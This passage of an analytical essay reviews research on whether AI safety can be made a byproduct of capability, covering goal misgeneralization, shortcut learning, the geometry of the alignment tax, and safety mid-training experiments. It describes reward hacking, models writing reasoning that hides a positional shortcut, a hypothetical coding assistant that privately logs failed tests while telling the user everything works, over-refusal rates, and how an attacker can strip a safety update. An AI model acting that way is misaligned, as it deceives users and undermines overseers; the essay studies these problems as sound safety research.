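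This result offers some support for the proposal to make aligned behaviour useful during training. The agent came to pursue something that had only been a means to a reward, and it kept doing so after that had stopped being useful. Honesty that had been useful throughout training might persist in the same way. But the developer doesn't get to decide which useful behaviour persists, and in CoinRun the one that did was running to the right.

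*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result in language models. The models were trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every label was right, but the models learned to choose by position rather than content. They also did this on data they had never trained on, and further training without the bias reversed the habit only unevenly.

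### Why the easier feature wins

Machine-learning researchers use "shortcut" to mean a cue that works in training but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) compares relying on shortcuts to rote learning. On a multiple-choice history exam that asks how many elephants Hannibal had, a student who has memorised the book can beat one who understands the period. Understanding also earns marks, but memorising suits the questions better.

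We can partly predict which cue a network will learn. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures. They trained two standard image classifiers on sets of images in which two of these features both predicted the label perfectly, then tested how accurately a simple decoder could read each feature from the network's internal activity. The networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. This order matched how easily a decoder could read each feature from the networks before training. In some layers, the neglected feature was harder to read after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

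A network can rely on an easy feature even when a harder one is more reliable. Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string carried a feature that a single layer of the network could extract, and the other half carried one that required a more complicated combination of digits. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easier one matched it 80% of the time, the network still relied mainly on the easier one. By the measure used above, the easier feature alone leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty, and the harder one alone leaves 0.469. The network had only 256 training examples, though, and more data might have changed the result.

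Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that such experiments tend to mix. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. They generated sets of 3,200 training examples with two features and made one more available by giving it a larger scale in the input. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied on the more available one more than a statistically ideal classifier would. With a scale 64 times as large, they still relied on it too much when it was right only 85% of the time.

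They found the same pattern in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the networks relied more on the bigger object. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. Linear networks, whose layers only add and scale their inputs, had little bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The researchers describe shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but their mathematical argument covers very wide two-layer networks and relies on several approximations, so it doesn't prove the general claim.

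In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose. If that carries over to language models, the cues most likely to displace a safety feature are the ones that almost always agree with it. These cues are also the hardest to notice, because a model that uses them behaves well in nearly every test.

A developer could try to exploit the bias by making the safety feature easier to learn than the alternatives. This would make the feature more likely but not necessary, which would still be useful. But it is hard to predict what a network will learn easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, favouring colour over shape, in 89% of 102 trials. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*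 (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in another set of mazes. If researchers can't yet predict whether an agent in a maze will follow colour or shape, they are a long way from predicting whether a language model will learn honesty more easily than its substitutes.

The order of training matters too. Brown and Young trained 12 agents to pursue one object each, and another 96 to pursue one object and then a second. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents trained twice still favoured what they had learned to pursue first, even when the second goal didn't include it. When the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents favoured the new shape much less than they otherwise would have, because the old feature already led them to the goal.

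The solution depended on where training had started, which supports the reply that training finds reachable solutions. This is also a reason to teach a safety feature early, before the model has a cue that does the same job. However, the agents were small image-processing networks in 8-by-8 mazes, and a language model learns far more than two goals.

### A feature the model represents but doesn't use

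In the experiment with binary digits, a decoder could read the easy feature from the network fairly accurately even when the feature was useless for predicting the label. Finding a representation of honesty inside a language model therefore wouldn't show that the model's reports depend on it. Hermann and Lampinen tested separately whether the network used each feature, with examples in which only one of the two still predicted the label.

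The same test would work on the coding assistant. The developer would collect cases in which the programmer sounds delighted but the code is broken, and check whether the assistant's report follows the tone or the code. Asking the assistant to explain its report is much less reliable. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers gave models worked multiple-choice examples, with the options reordered so that the answer was always A. The models wrote reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%.

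### How many distinguishing cases training needs

A developer can add training cases in which only the safety feature gives the right answer, but a few may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a theorem about this. They scale the rewards so that an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each situation. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which the intended goal and a substitute call for different behaviour. Let $\varepsilon$ be the slack in training, meaning how far below the best possible average it may stop. If

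$$\alpha \leq \varepsilon,$$

then an agent that pursues the substitute everywhere can still count as nearly optimal. Even if it earns nothing in the distinguishing situations, its average falls by at most $\alpha$. With 1% distinguishing cases and 2% slack, for example, training could stop at an agent that has never learned the intended goal. The theorem shows only that such an agent is among the acceptable results. It doesn't say how often training will produce one.

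The experiments used a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze and varied the share of distinguishing cases from 0.001% to 10%. In two of the mazes, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough. Including CoinRun, where 2% worked, the necessary share varied about tenfold among very simple games. Nobody has a comparable figure for honesty in a language model, so the 1% share in the logs example might be plenty or far too little.

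A developer can search for cases where the agent does badly instead of adding more cases at random. The researchers measure this with regret, the difference between what an agent earns in a situation and what the best agent would earn there. An adversary program looks for situations with high regret and puts them into training more often. If a mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

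In theory, an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum will also be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any mixture of the situations covered. In the experiments, training with the most advanced adversary, which could calculate the best possible score exactly, still worked when only 0.001% of the original cases were distinguishing. When that adversary had to estimate the best score from experience, training with it did worse than ordinary training in the game of keys and chests.

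The method also assumes a reliable reward for the intended goal in those rare situations. If nobody detected that a report from the coding assistant was false, the report would produce no regret, so the adversary would not select cases like it for training.

### When safety data and task data overlap

Companies often take a model that already has safety training and fine-tune it for a task such as coding. Some add safety examples so that the model doesn't lose its good behaviour. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, worked out how much capability this can cost. Their developer penalises the model for departing from the safety examples, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$. The resulting loss of capability $G_f$ obeys

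$$G_f \leq \lambda \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{KL}\big(\hat{\mu}(x) \,\|\, \mu_f(x)\big).$$

The sum includes only inputs $x$ that occur in both the safety data and the task data. $\hat{D}(x)$ is how common $x$ is in the safety data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much the safety data's answers, $\hat{\mu}(x)$, differ from the task data's answers, $\mu_f(x)$.

Suppose both data sets contain the log with three failed tests. The safety data pair it with a report of the failures, while the task data, which the developer took from reports that users liked, pair it with "all tests pass". The model can't match both, so the bound is above zero. The bound is zero if the two data sets share no inputs, or if they give the same answer for every input they share.

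These two ways of removing the performance tax differ in whether they make safe behaviour necessary for learning the task. When the safety data and task data share no inputs, the safety examples don't interfere with the task, but learning the task doesn't require safe behaviour either. The proof compares the trained model with a hypothetical one that gives the task data's answers to task inputs and the safety data's answers to everything else. This hypothetical model has no performance tax, but it fails the requirement to use the safety feature in all contexts. If the developer instead rewrites the task data so that they too report the three failures, the model can't learn the task data properly without learning to give that report. This ties safety to capability, but only for inputs like those in the data.

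The theory also covers the loss of safety, which can shrink with a stronger penalty or with safety examples that resemble those from the model's original alignment training. The resemblance matters because a company that fine-tunes someone else's model often can't get the original data and has to use a substitute. Although the title refers to fundamental trade-offs, an upper bound shows only that the loss can't exceed a certain amount, not that every method must cause some loss.

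Chen and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on code changes, which overlapped little with the alignment data, reduced capability the least. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions that overlapped much more, reduced it more. Keeping the model's parameters close to their aligned values preserved alignment but limited the gain in capability.

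The "alignment data" in these tests came from Orca, a general set of instructions for tasks such as summarising and reasoning, with answers written by GPT-4. The experiments therefore measured how one kind of instruction training interferes with another. They support the mathematics of overlap, but they did not test whether a model loses honesty or starts answering harmful requests.

### Whether the tie survives deployment

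*Making alignment a law of the universe* treats deployment as a third environment, after pretraining and post-training, in which each session is a short-lived instance in a world that the prompt defines. The model's parameters are fixed during deployment, which gives some protection because a user who praises a false report doesn't train the model to write more of them. Later fine-tuning can remove the safety feature, but even without fine-tuning, the new environment may break the link between safety and capability.

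An assistant whose only memory between sessions is its report to the user could learn either to tell the user the truth or to keep the next session informed, and both habits would serve it equally well in training. If a company then deploys it with a private notes file, an assistant that learned to tell the user the truth will still do so, but one that learned to keep the next session informed can record three failed tests in its notes and tell the user that everything works. No training case distinguished the two habits, just as no training level in CoinRun distinguished the coin from the end of the level.

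## How far safety and capability overlap inside a model

Two coding assistants can write identical reports throughout training even if honesty and programming are connected differently inside them. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) assumes that a model represents safety and capability as directions, and proposes describing the connection between them as an angle. The paper is a theoretical preprint with no experiments. It is useful because it defines the alignment tax precisely enough for others to work out what follows, including some consequences Young doesn't draw about whether safety can be made a necessary byproduct of capability gains.

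### Safety and capability as directions

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Two numbers can mark a point on a map, and in the same way these lists, which contain thousands of numbers in real models, mark points in a space with many more dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in this space, so moving a point in one of these directions strengthens the corresponding concept. Some of the best evidence comes from 2024 work, cited by Young, in which a single direction controlled whether a chat model refused a request.

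Young represents safety by one direction of this kind. The direction of a capability is the one in which a small shift in the model's representations raises a test score fastest. Training moves these representations. The change in safety, $S$, is how far they move on average along the safety direction, and the change in capability, $C$, is how far they move on average along the capability direction. The angle between the two directions is $a$. At 0° the directions are the same, at 90° movement along one produces no movement along the other, and at 180° they are opposite.

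Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty on models whose outputs drift far from those of the original. Young simplifies this penalty to a limit $B$ on the length of the arrow. The greatest change in safety that is compatible with a given change in capability is then

$$S = C\cos a + \sin a\,\sqrt{B^2 - C^2}.$$

The first term is the safety that comes with the capability, because moving $C$ along the capability direction also moves the arrow $C\cos a$ along the safety direction. The rest of the permitted movement, $\sqrt{B^2 - C^2}$, can go at right angles to the capability direction without changing capability, and a fraction $\sin a$ of it counts towards safety.

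Young defines the tax rate as the square of the safety direction's projection onto the capability subspace, which contains every direction that mixing the capabilities can produce. With a single capability, the rate is $\tau = \cos^2 a$, where $a$ is the angle between the safety and capability directions. The rate is 0 when the safety direction is perpendicular to every capability direction and 1 when it lies within the subspace. A model that must keep its capabilities unchanged can gain at most $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$ in safety, where $B$ is the limit at a tax rate of 0. At a tax rate of 0.25, the limit is still 87% of $B$.

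### What squaring hides

The tax rate is the squared cosine of the angle, so it doesn't show whether the cosine is positive or negative. With $B = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, the greatest possible gain in safety is 1.0 at 60° and 0.5 at 120°, but the tax rate is 0.25 at both angles.

The difference matters even more for a developer who trains only for safety. Using the whole limit on safety changes capability by $B\cos a$, which is a gain of 0.5 at 60° and a loss of 0.5 at 120°. Young wants developers to measure tax rates before alignment training so that they know which abilities will suffer, but they can't tell from the rate alone whether an ability will suffer or improve. They could tell from the sign of the cosine, which anyone who can measure the squared cosine can also report.

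The paper wrongly calls the case $a = 0$ an unavoidable trade-off. Its equation then reduces to $S = C$, so safety and capability rise together, and the description would fit 180° instead. Young's examples of lasting overlap have a similar problem, because they are overlaps between capability and danger. Persuasive writing and manipulation may draw on the same skills, such as modelling the reader's beliefs, and knowledge of advanced chemistry may overlap with knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds. If safety means less manipulation, its angle with persuasive writing is obtuse.

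Young briefly considers the opposite reading, in which adding a capability necessarily also activates "safety-relevant" computation, so that capable models become harder to misuse. This is close to the proposal to tie safety to capability. But a computation can be relevant to safety without making the model safe, as with an understanding of deception.

The paper's negative-tax corollary does handle acute angles correctly. It covers cases where the shift that improves capability also points partly towards safety. At 60°, a model whose capability stays the same can gain at most 0.87 in safety, while one that gains 0.5 in capability can gain 1.0. Beyond that point, because the total shift is limited, further capability gains reduce the safety gain, which falls to 0.5 when the capability gain reaches its maximum of 1.0.

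### The least safety a capable model can have

These figures give the most safety that a developer could get, but necessity depends on the least. Young doesn't calculate the least, although it follows from an inequality in the paper's proof:

$$(S - C\cos a)^2 \leq \sin^2 a\,(B^2 - C^2).$$

Young takes the positive square root, which gives the upper edge of what is possible. The negative root gives the lower edge:

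$$S_{\min} = C\cos a - \sin a\,\sqrt{B^2 - C^2}.$$

At the lower edge, training has used the movement left over from capability to go away from safety. For $B = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, the two edges are:

| Angle | Tax rate | Greatest change in safety | Least change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.97 | +0.64 | +0.34 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +1.00 | −0.50 |
| 90° | 0 | +0.87 | −0.87 |
| 120° | 0.25 | +0.50 | −1.00 |
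| 170° | 0.97 | −0.34 | −0.64 |

At 60° the tax is negative in Young's sense, yet a model can make the same capability gain and end up 0.5 less safe than it started. A negative tax therefore doesn't make safety a necessary byproduct of capability gains. A developer who wants both can have them with little sacrifice, but one who wants only capability, or who trains carelessly, may still get an unsafe model.

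Safety has to rise only when the lower edge is above zero. For a gain in capability, this requires an acute angle and

$$C > B\sin a.$$

At 60°, the guarantee holds only if the capability gain exceeds 87% of $B$, the limit on how far someone can move the model. At 10°, the gain has to exceed only 17% of $B$, so the guarantee is much easier to satisfy, but it still depends on the limit. With a capability gain of 0.5 at 10°, the guarantee fails once $B$ exceeds about 2.9, which a developer could reach by weakening the penalty on drift. Safety has to rise with capability whatever the limit only when the angle is exactly 0°.

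A mixture of capabilities could overlap with safety more than any one of them does. Suppose the safety direction lies halfway between two perpendicular capability directions, 45° from each, so that $S = (C_1 + C_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Any change to the model that raises both capabilities must then raise safety too, however large the change is. For this to be true of honesty, however, honesty would have to consist entirely of skills, and a con artist can have those skills too.

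The numbers are not reliable predictions about real models. Young's equation describes small movements near the starting model, and the directions may change as training continues. It also averages over inputs, so a model could become safer on average and still behave dangerously in a few contexts. The results also depend on choosing the right safety direction, since one that tracks polite refusals would be a poor guide to whether the coding assistant reports three failed tests.

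### Overlap that comes from the data, and overlap that comes from crowding

Young also considers how the tax changes as models grow, using superposition, the idea that models represent more features than they have dimensions. Unrelated features then can't all be perpendicular, so some overlap just for lack of space. If unrelated capabilities point in random directions, each adds $1/d$ to the tax rate on average, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. A hundred of them would add about 0.024 in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.012 in one with 8,192.

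Other overlap doesn't shrink, because it comes from how features occur together in the data and from what the tasks require. A capability whose cosine with safety is 0.5 for this reason adds 0.25 at either size. Young calls this the irreducible part of the tax. The accidental part shrinks with size only if the number of unrelated capabilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. If that number grows in proportion to the dimensions, the tax is as large in a larger model as in a smaller one.

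A tie between safety and capability that comes from crowding in a small model would probably disappear in a larger one. A lasting tie needs irreducible overlap with a positive sign. Young attributes irreducible overlap to the structure of the world in one passage and to the distribution of the data in another. The difference matters because developers can change the training data but can't change chemistry. In these terms, the proposal to rewrite training data is an attempt to create irreducible overlap between safety and capability, and the lower edge shows how close to complete that overlap would have to be.

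Young suggests measuring the tax rate for each ability across models of different sizes from one family. If the rate falls with size, the overlap is accidental, and if it levels off, the overlap is intrinsic.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) come fairly close to this question in *Value Entanglement*, although they studied overlap between different kinds of value. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 for the language model Qwen2.5-7B and 0.40 for the larger Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen's grammar rating was −3.77 for a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 for a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean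 water.

A second set of sentences mentioned objects of various prices in passing, such as the watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with people's judgments of how moral the described action was, but at only 0.30 with the logarithm of the object's price.

The researchers then found the direction in the model's activity that separates good deeds from bad ones, and reversed the activity along it while the model answered. The model's moral judgements became less accurate, but the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 when the researchers intervened at the best layer. Intervening at some layers also improved its grammar ratings.

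So morality and competence overlapped inside these models, and the models were more competent without the overlap. Further capability training could therefore remove such an overlap. The large closed models in the study did not conflate the two in their ratings, though some smaller closed ones did. For an overlap to last, it has to help with the task, meaning that the safety feature must add information about the right output.

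The amount of entanglement was almost uncorrelated with a model's parameter count or the width of its internal representation. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that superposition isn't the cause. It counts somewhat against crowding, but they compared models from different families with different training data, and Young's test needs a single family. Cho and colleagues also found the overlap in raw pretrained models, so safety training wasn't required to produce it. They suspect that it comes from the many uses of the word "good" in ordinary text. If so, text can create an overlap between morality and unrelated skills without anyone intending it, which is mildly encouraging for people who want to design such an overlap.

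### The claim that safety and capability generally oppose each other

The gradient of a score is the direction of change in a model's parameters that raises the score fastest. Safety would be much harder to tie to capability if the angle between their gradients were naturally obtuse, because training for capability would then work against safety. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) states as a theorem that the two gradients are "generally anti-aligned" where capability is high.

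Yao supports this claim with a two-sentence sketch. Capability, Yao argues, rewards learning broad statistical patterns, while safety requires keeping to sharp, arbitrary exceptions, so smoothing over the data to learn the patterns erodes the exceptions. The paper's appendices contain proofs of several other theorems but not of this one, and Yao measured no gradients. Yao also does not define "generally", so it is unclear what measurement would refute the claim.

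The sketch describes some safety rules, such as a ban on editing tests, which is a sharp exception to the habit of doing whatever makes tests pass. But reporting test results accurately is a regular pattern that a model could learn from thousands of examples. Capability also needs sharp exceptions, since one missing bracket can break an otherwise correct program.

There is also a geometric reason for doubt. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so systematic opposition would need a specific cause, such as users who reward false claims of success. Such causes exist and may well produce opposing gradients for particular abilities and safety properties. However, Yao's theorem is about capability as such, not about particular rewards.

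Even if the safety and capability directions did oppose each other, there would be more room for joint gains than Yao suggests. When the directions are 120° apart, a model with a limit of 1 can still gain 0.5 in safety and 0.5 in capability. Joint gains become impossible only when the directions are exact opposites. The OpenAI experiment found a joint gain, since rewards for good conduct came with higher programming scores, though it doesn't show what the gradients were. For now, the theorem is better read as a conjecture, and the measurement it suggests is worth making separately for each safety property and each ability.

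### Keeping safety training out of capability's way

Several methods for lowering the performance tax let safety training change only the parts of the model that its other abilities don't use, which effectively makes the angle 90°.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this by looking at what goes into each layer. Much of a layer's work consists of multiplying its input by a matrix of parameters, $W$. The researchers ran the model on 1,000 general questions about common sense, mathematics and code, and recorded the inputs as a matrix $K$. If a change $\Delta$ to the parameters satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

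$$(W + \Delta)K = WK,$$

so the layer produces the same output for those questions as it did before. The changes that satisfy this condition make up the null space of $K$. At each step of reinforcement learning, the method (NSPO) calculates the change that would improve safety and keeps only the part inside the null space. Real models leave few directions completely unused, so in practice NSPO also treats very lightly used ones as free.

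The researchers applied NSPO to Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two small chat models that already had some safety training. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for the Llama model and from 13.8% to 0.5% for the Qwen model. On most of the seven capability tests, the loss was under one percentage point, and some scores rose. The largest loss was 2.9 points, for the Llama model on a test of following instructions. Young says NSPO's exceptions were in mathematics and coding, but the losses there were smaller. None of the main benchmarks was designed to detect unnecessary refusals.

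Without the projection, reinforcement learning made the models safe but damaged their abilities. Adding the ordinary penalty on drift protected the abilities but lost much of the safety. NSPO retained most of both. But when the researchers increased the number of general questions from 500 to 2,000, a trade-off returned: the models kept more capability and gained less safety, because a larger sample leaves a smaller null space. Young's formula would predict this, since protecting more capabilities raises $\tau$ and leaves less room to improve safety without losing capability.

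OGPSA, the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, works with gradients instead of inputs. It calculates one gradient from a small sample of helpful answers and another from examples about truthfulness, then subtracts from each safety update the part that lies along either gradient. If the safety update is (3, 4) and general abilities depend on the first coordinate, OGPSA changes it to (0, 4).

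The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples of safe answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Its score for following instructions fell from 64.3% to 51.9% with ordinary training, but only to 64.0% with OGPSA. Its score on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks, rose from 44.8% to 95.5% with ordinary training and to 97.1% with OGPSA. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, OGPSA preserved more of the model's ability to follow instructions than ordinary training did, but led to a lower StrongREJECT score, 94.5% against 99.9%.

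The headline result is the average gain over the starting model across ten benchmarks, which OGPSA raised from 33.98% to 42.74% for the Qwen model and from 19.74% to 32.98% for the Llama model. This is an average of relative changes, so a benchmark with very low scores can dominate it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the Qwen model scored 3.3% at the start, 0.5% after ordinary training and 3.0% after OGPSA. That 2.5-point difference accounts for about 7.5 points of the 8.8-point improvement in Qwen's average. The researchers advise readers to look at the individual scores, and the instruction-following result is stronger evidence than the average.

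The gradients have to be recalculated during training. In one experiment, the Qwen model scored 3.35% on SimpleQA when the researchers updated the protected directions every five steps, but 1.50% when they calculated them only once, about the same as with no protection. An angle in Young's geometry that is measured before training may therefore be out of date by the end.

Young argues that holding a capability fixed can reduce conflict between two safety goals as well as protect the capability. Suppose that helpfulness and harmlessness are perpendicular, and that reasoning has a cosine of 0.5 with helpfulness and −0.5 with harmlessness. With no constraint, the largest equal gain in both is 0.71 for $B = 1$. With reasoning held fixed, Young's formula gives 0.82, but it measures each gain as a fraction of the most that is possible under the constraint, which is now only 0.87. The actual gain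 is 0.82 × 0.87, or 0.71 again. As with the safe and unsafe agents, a constraint can't raise the best attainable result, though in this example it doesn't lower it either.

### Cheap to add, cheap to remove

The same property that keeps NSPO's alignment tax low also makes its safety update easy to remove. If $\Delta K = 0$, then $-\Delta K = 0$, so subtracting the update would restore the old behaviour without affecting the layer's output on the general questions.

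In Young's model, when capability is held fixed ($C = 0$), the change in safety can range from $-B\sin a$ to $B\sin a$. The most safety a developer can add without changing capability is therefore also the most that an attacker with the same limit can remove without changing it. This maximum is all of $B$ when $a$ is 90°, but only 17% of $B$ when $a$ is 10°. An attacker who can move the model further than the developer did can remove more safety than the developer added.

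An obtuse angle between safety and capability doesn't protect against the removal of safety, because removing it tends to improve capability. Only a small acute angle offers both a low tax and some resistance to removal, because adding safety then also adds capability, and losing a lot of safety reduces capability. Orthogonal methods give up this link between safety and capability in exchange for a tax close to zero on an existing model. That trade-off is reasonable for a company that controls its model's parameters and wants to keep the model useful and safe, but it is worse for a company that publishes the parameters, since anybody can then train the model further.

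The geometry doesn't determine how hard it is to find the update that removes safety. Someone without a copy of the original model can't subtract the difference and would have to find a suitable change through further training. The OGPSA researchers tested an attack that searches automatically for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. It succeeded 32% of the time against a Qwen model with ordinary training on safe answers, and 26% against one trained with OGPSA. With training on pairs of answers, the rates were 54% without OGPSA and 24% with it. Keeping safety perpendicular to capability evidently didn't make the model easier to fool with this kind of prompt. But a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, and the main experiments on NSPO and OGPSA don't include an attacker who does.

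## Experiments that build safety into pretraining and mid-training

Safety that is added to a finished model is easy to separate from the model's abilities. Several groups have instead added safety while the model was still acquiring its abilities, which is when safety and capability should become linked according to the proposal to rewrite training data. Their experiments could show that safety and capability can improve together or, as a stronger result, that capability depends on safety.

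### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data contains a great deal of text about AI, including many stories about machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether training on text about well-behaved AI makes a model behave better as an AI assistant. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. One model got ordinary data. Another also got synthetic articles, lectures and stories, about 1% of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the aligned action. A third got similar documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action. For a fourth, the researchers filtered out most text about AI.

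The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown, that would help with many different goals. On questions whose scenarios the synthetic documents covered, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Documents about aligned AI lowered this to 9%, while documents about misaligned AI raised it to 51%. Filtering lowered it only to 31%, so adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. One possible reason is that many of the good examples show an AI considering the misaligned action and rejecting it, which the model trained on filtered data would rarely have seen.

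The researchers had generated an average of 2,815 aligned documents for each of these questions, so the model's training had covered them thoroughly. But documents about aligned AI also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on 1,503 other questions, for which the researchers had generated none. So the effect spread to new scenarios, though only in a test where the model picks one of two given answers.

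Training on the aligned documents came with a small loss of capability. After post-training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven benchmarks and the model trained with aligned documents averaged 45%. The score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85% to 74%, while the score for following instructions stayed at 62%. When the researchers added the documents only in mid-training, or in a short stage after it, the average was 47%. In both of these late versions, the score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, fell from 53% to 47%, although the researchers describe general knowledge as largely unaffected. Because each run took about 20,000 GPU hours, they did only one per condition, so some of these differences may be chance.

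Conduct changed a lot here and ability changed little, so safety and capability were closer to independent than tied. Filtering had a similar effect, cutting misaligned choices by 14 percentage points before post-training and lowering average capability by only one point afterwards. The most informative comparison would be with the model trained on documents about misaligned AI, because if it reasoned as well as the others, ability would clearly not require good conduct. The main capability results do not include that model.

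### One format for safety and general reasoning

*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the proposal itself. It argues that safe answers and useful answers both require working out what the user wants, recalling the relevant facts, and foreseeing an answer's consequences. For example, a model needs knowledge of authentication to help people recover their accounts, and the same knowledge helps it recognise an attempt to break into someone else's.

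The researchers collected about 185,000 prompts, of which 77% were ordinary tasks and 23% were harmful requests. For each prompt, the model they were training used a reference answer and a "safe" or "unsafe" label to write a short document under seven headings, including relevant knowledge, possible consequences and the best feasible path. It then wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A larger model checked the results, and the researchers kept the best version for each prompt. They then continued pretraining the original model on about 200 million tokens of this material, with ordinary tasks and harmful requests mixed together.

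They applied the method to three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, averaged here over seven tests. The general score is the average of seven other tests, which cover knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and following instructions.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | General score before | General score after |
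|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 6.6% | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 4.9% | 70.3% | 77.1% |

Attack success fell by 72% for the smallest model and by 81% for the other two. In two of Meta's small Llama models, it fell by 68% and 86%, and general scores also rose. So safety and capability can improve together under one training method.

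As with GPT-4 and its raw version, however, comparing a trained model with a raw one makes the capability gain look larger than it is. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 5% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true, and 44% after mid-training. It probably improved because it learned to give answers, since it is unlikely to have learned that much about the world from 200 million tokens, most of which it generated itself.

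A fairer comparison is with a base model that has also been fine-tuned. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the original models on about 10,000 examples, half of them about safety, with reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They fine-tuned the mid-trained models on the same mix of prompts, with reasoning that those models had written. At 4 billion parameters, the mid-trained model still had the higher general score, 74.9% versus 68.1%. At 8 billion, the scores were nearly equal, at 78.1% for the mid-trained model and 78.3% for the original. Attacks succeeded less often on the mid-trained model at both sizes (3.4% versus 10.5% at 8 billion). In the largest model, then, the capability gain disappeared, but mid-training still improved safety with almost no loss of capability.

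The safety tests also measure only whether a model fulfils harmful requests, not whether a coding assistant would tell its user that three tests had failed.

### What the capability gain depended on

The most revealing experiment in *Safety Mid-Training* varied the share of harmful requests while keeping the total amount of data fixed. It used Qwen3-4B without later fine-tuning. Attack success and the general score are each averaged over three tests, so they differ slightly from the figures above.

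| Share of harmful requests in the data | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.6% | 1.1% | 80.2% |
| 25% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 81.6% |
| 50% | 9.0% | 19.4% | 79.9% |
| 75% | 4.7% | 34.9% | 79.8% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 88.0% | 45.0% |

On the same tests, the raw model had an attack success rate of 42.3% and a general score of 48.3%. Mid-training with the standard 25% harmful requests raised the general score by 33.3 points, and mid-training with no harmful requests raised it by 31.9. About 96% of the capability gain therefore came without any safety data. The remaining 1.4 points could easily be chance, because each test had at most 300 questions. The two mid-trained models had the same score on MMLU.

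The model trained without harmful requests fulfilled slightly more of them than the raw model did. It has nearly all the ability without the added safety, so for this method and this level of ability, it is a counterexample to the claim that safety is a necessary byproduct of capability. A developer who wanted only the general score could leave out the safety data and score almost as well.

Practising ordinary tasks in the shared format, which includes a heading for possible consequences, didn't teach the same model to turn down harmful requests. It also needed to see harmful requests with suitable answers, much as the OpenAI experiment on beneficial traits needed the right reward as well as the right conversations. The standard mix replaced a quarter of the general data with safety examples without lowering the general score. The safety examples may have provided some useful practice in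 reasoning, but it is just as possible that the model already had more general data than it needed.

The standard model also refused 9.7% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.1% for the model without safety data, a drawback that the general score doesn't include.

Another experiment supports the shared format. The researchers removed the material on intent, knowledge or consequences from the training data, one at a time. Removing the material on consequences raised attack success across all nine safety tests from 8.0% to 12.3% and lowered the score across nine general tests from 74.4% to 61.7%. The figures were 9.0% and 65.0% without the material on knowledge, and 10.7% and 73.0% without the material on intent. Reasoning about consequences seems to have helped with both safety and general tasks, as we would expect from the researchers' argument.

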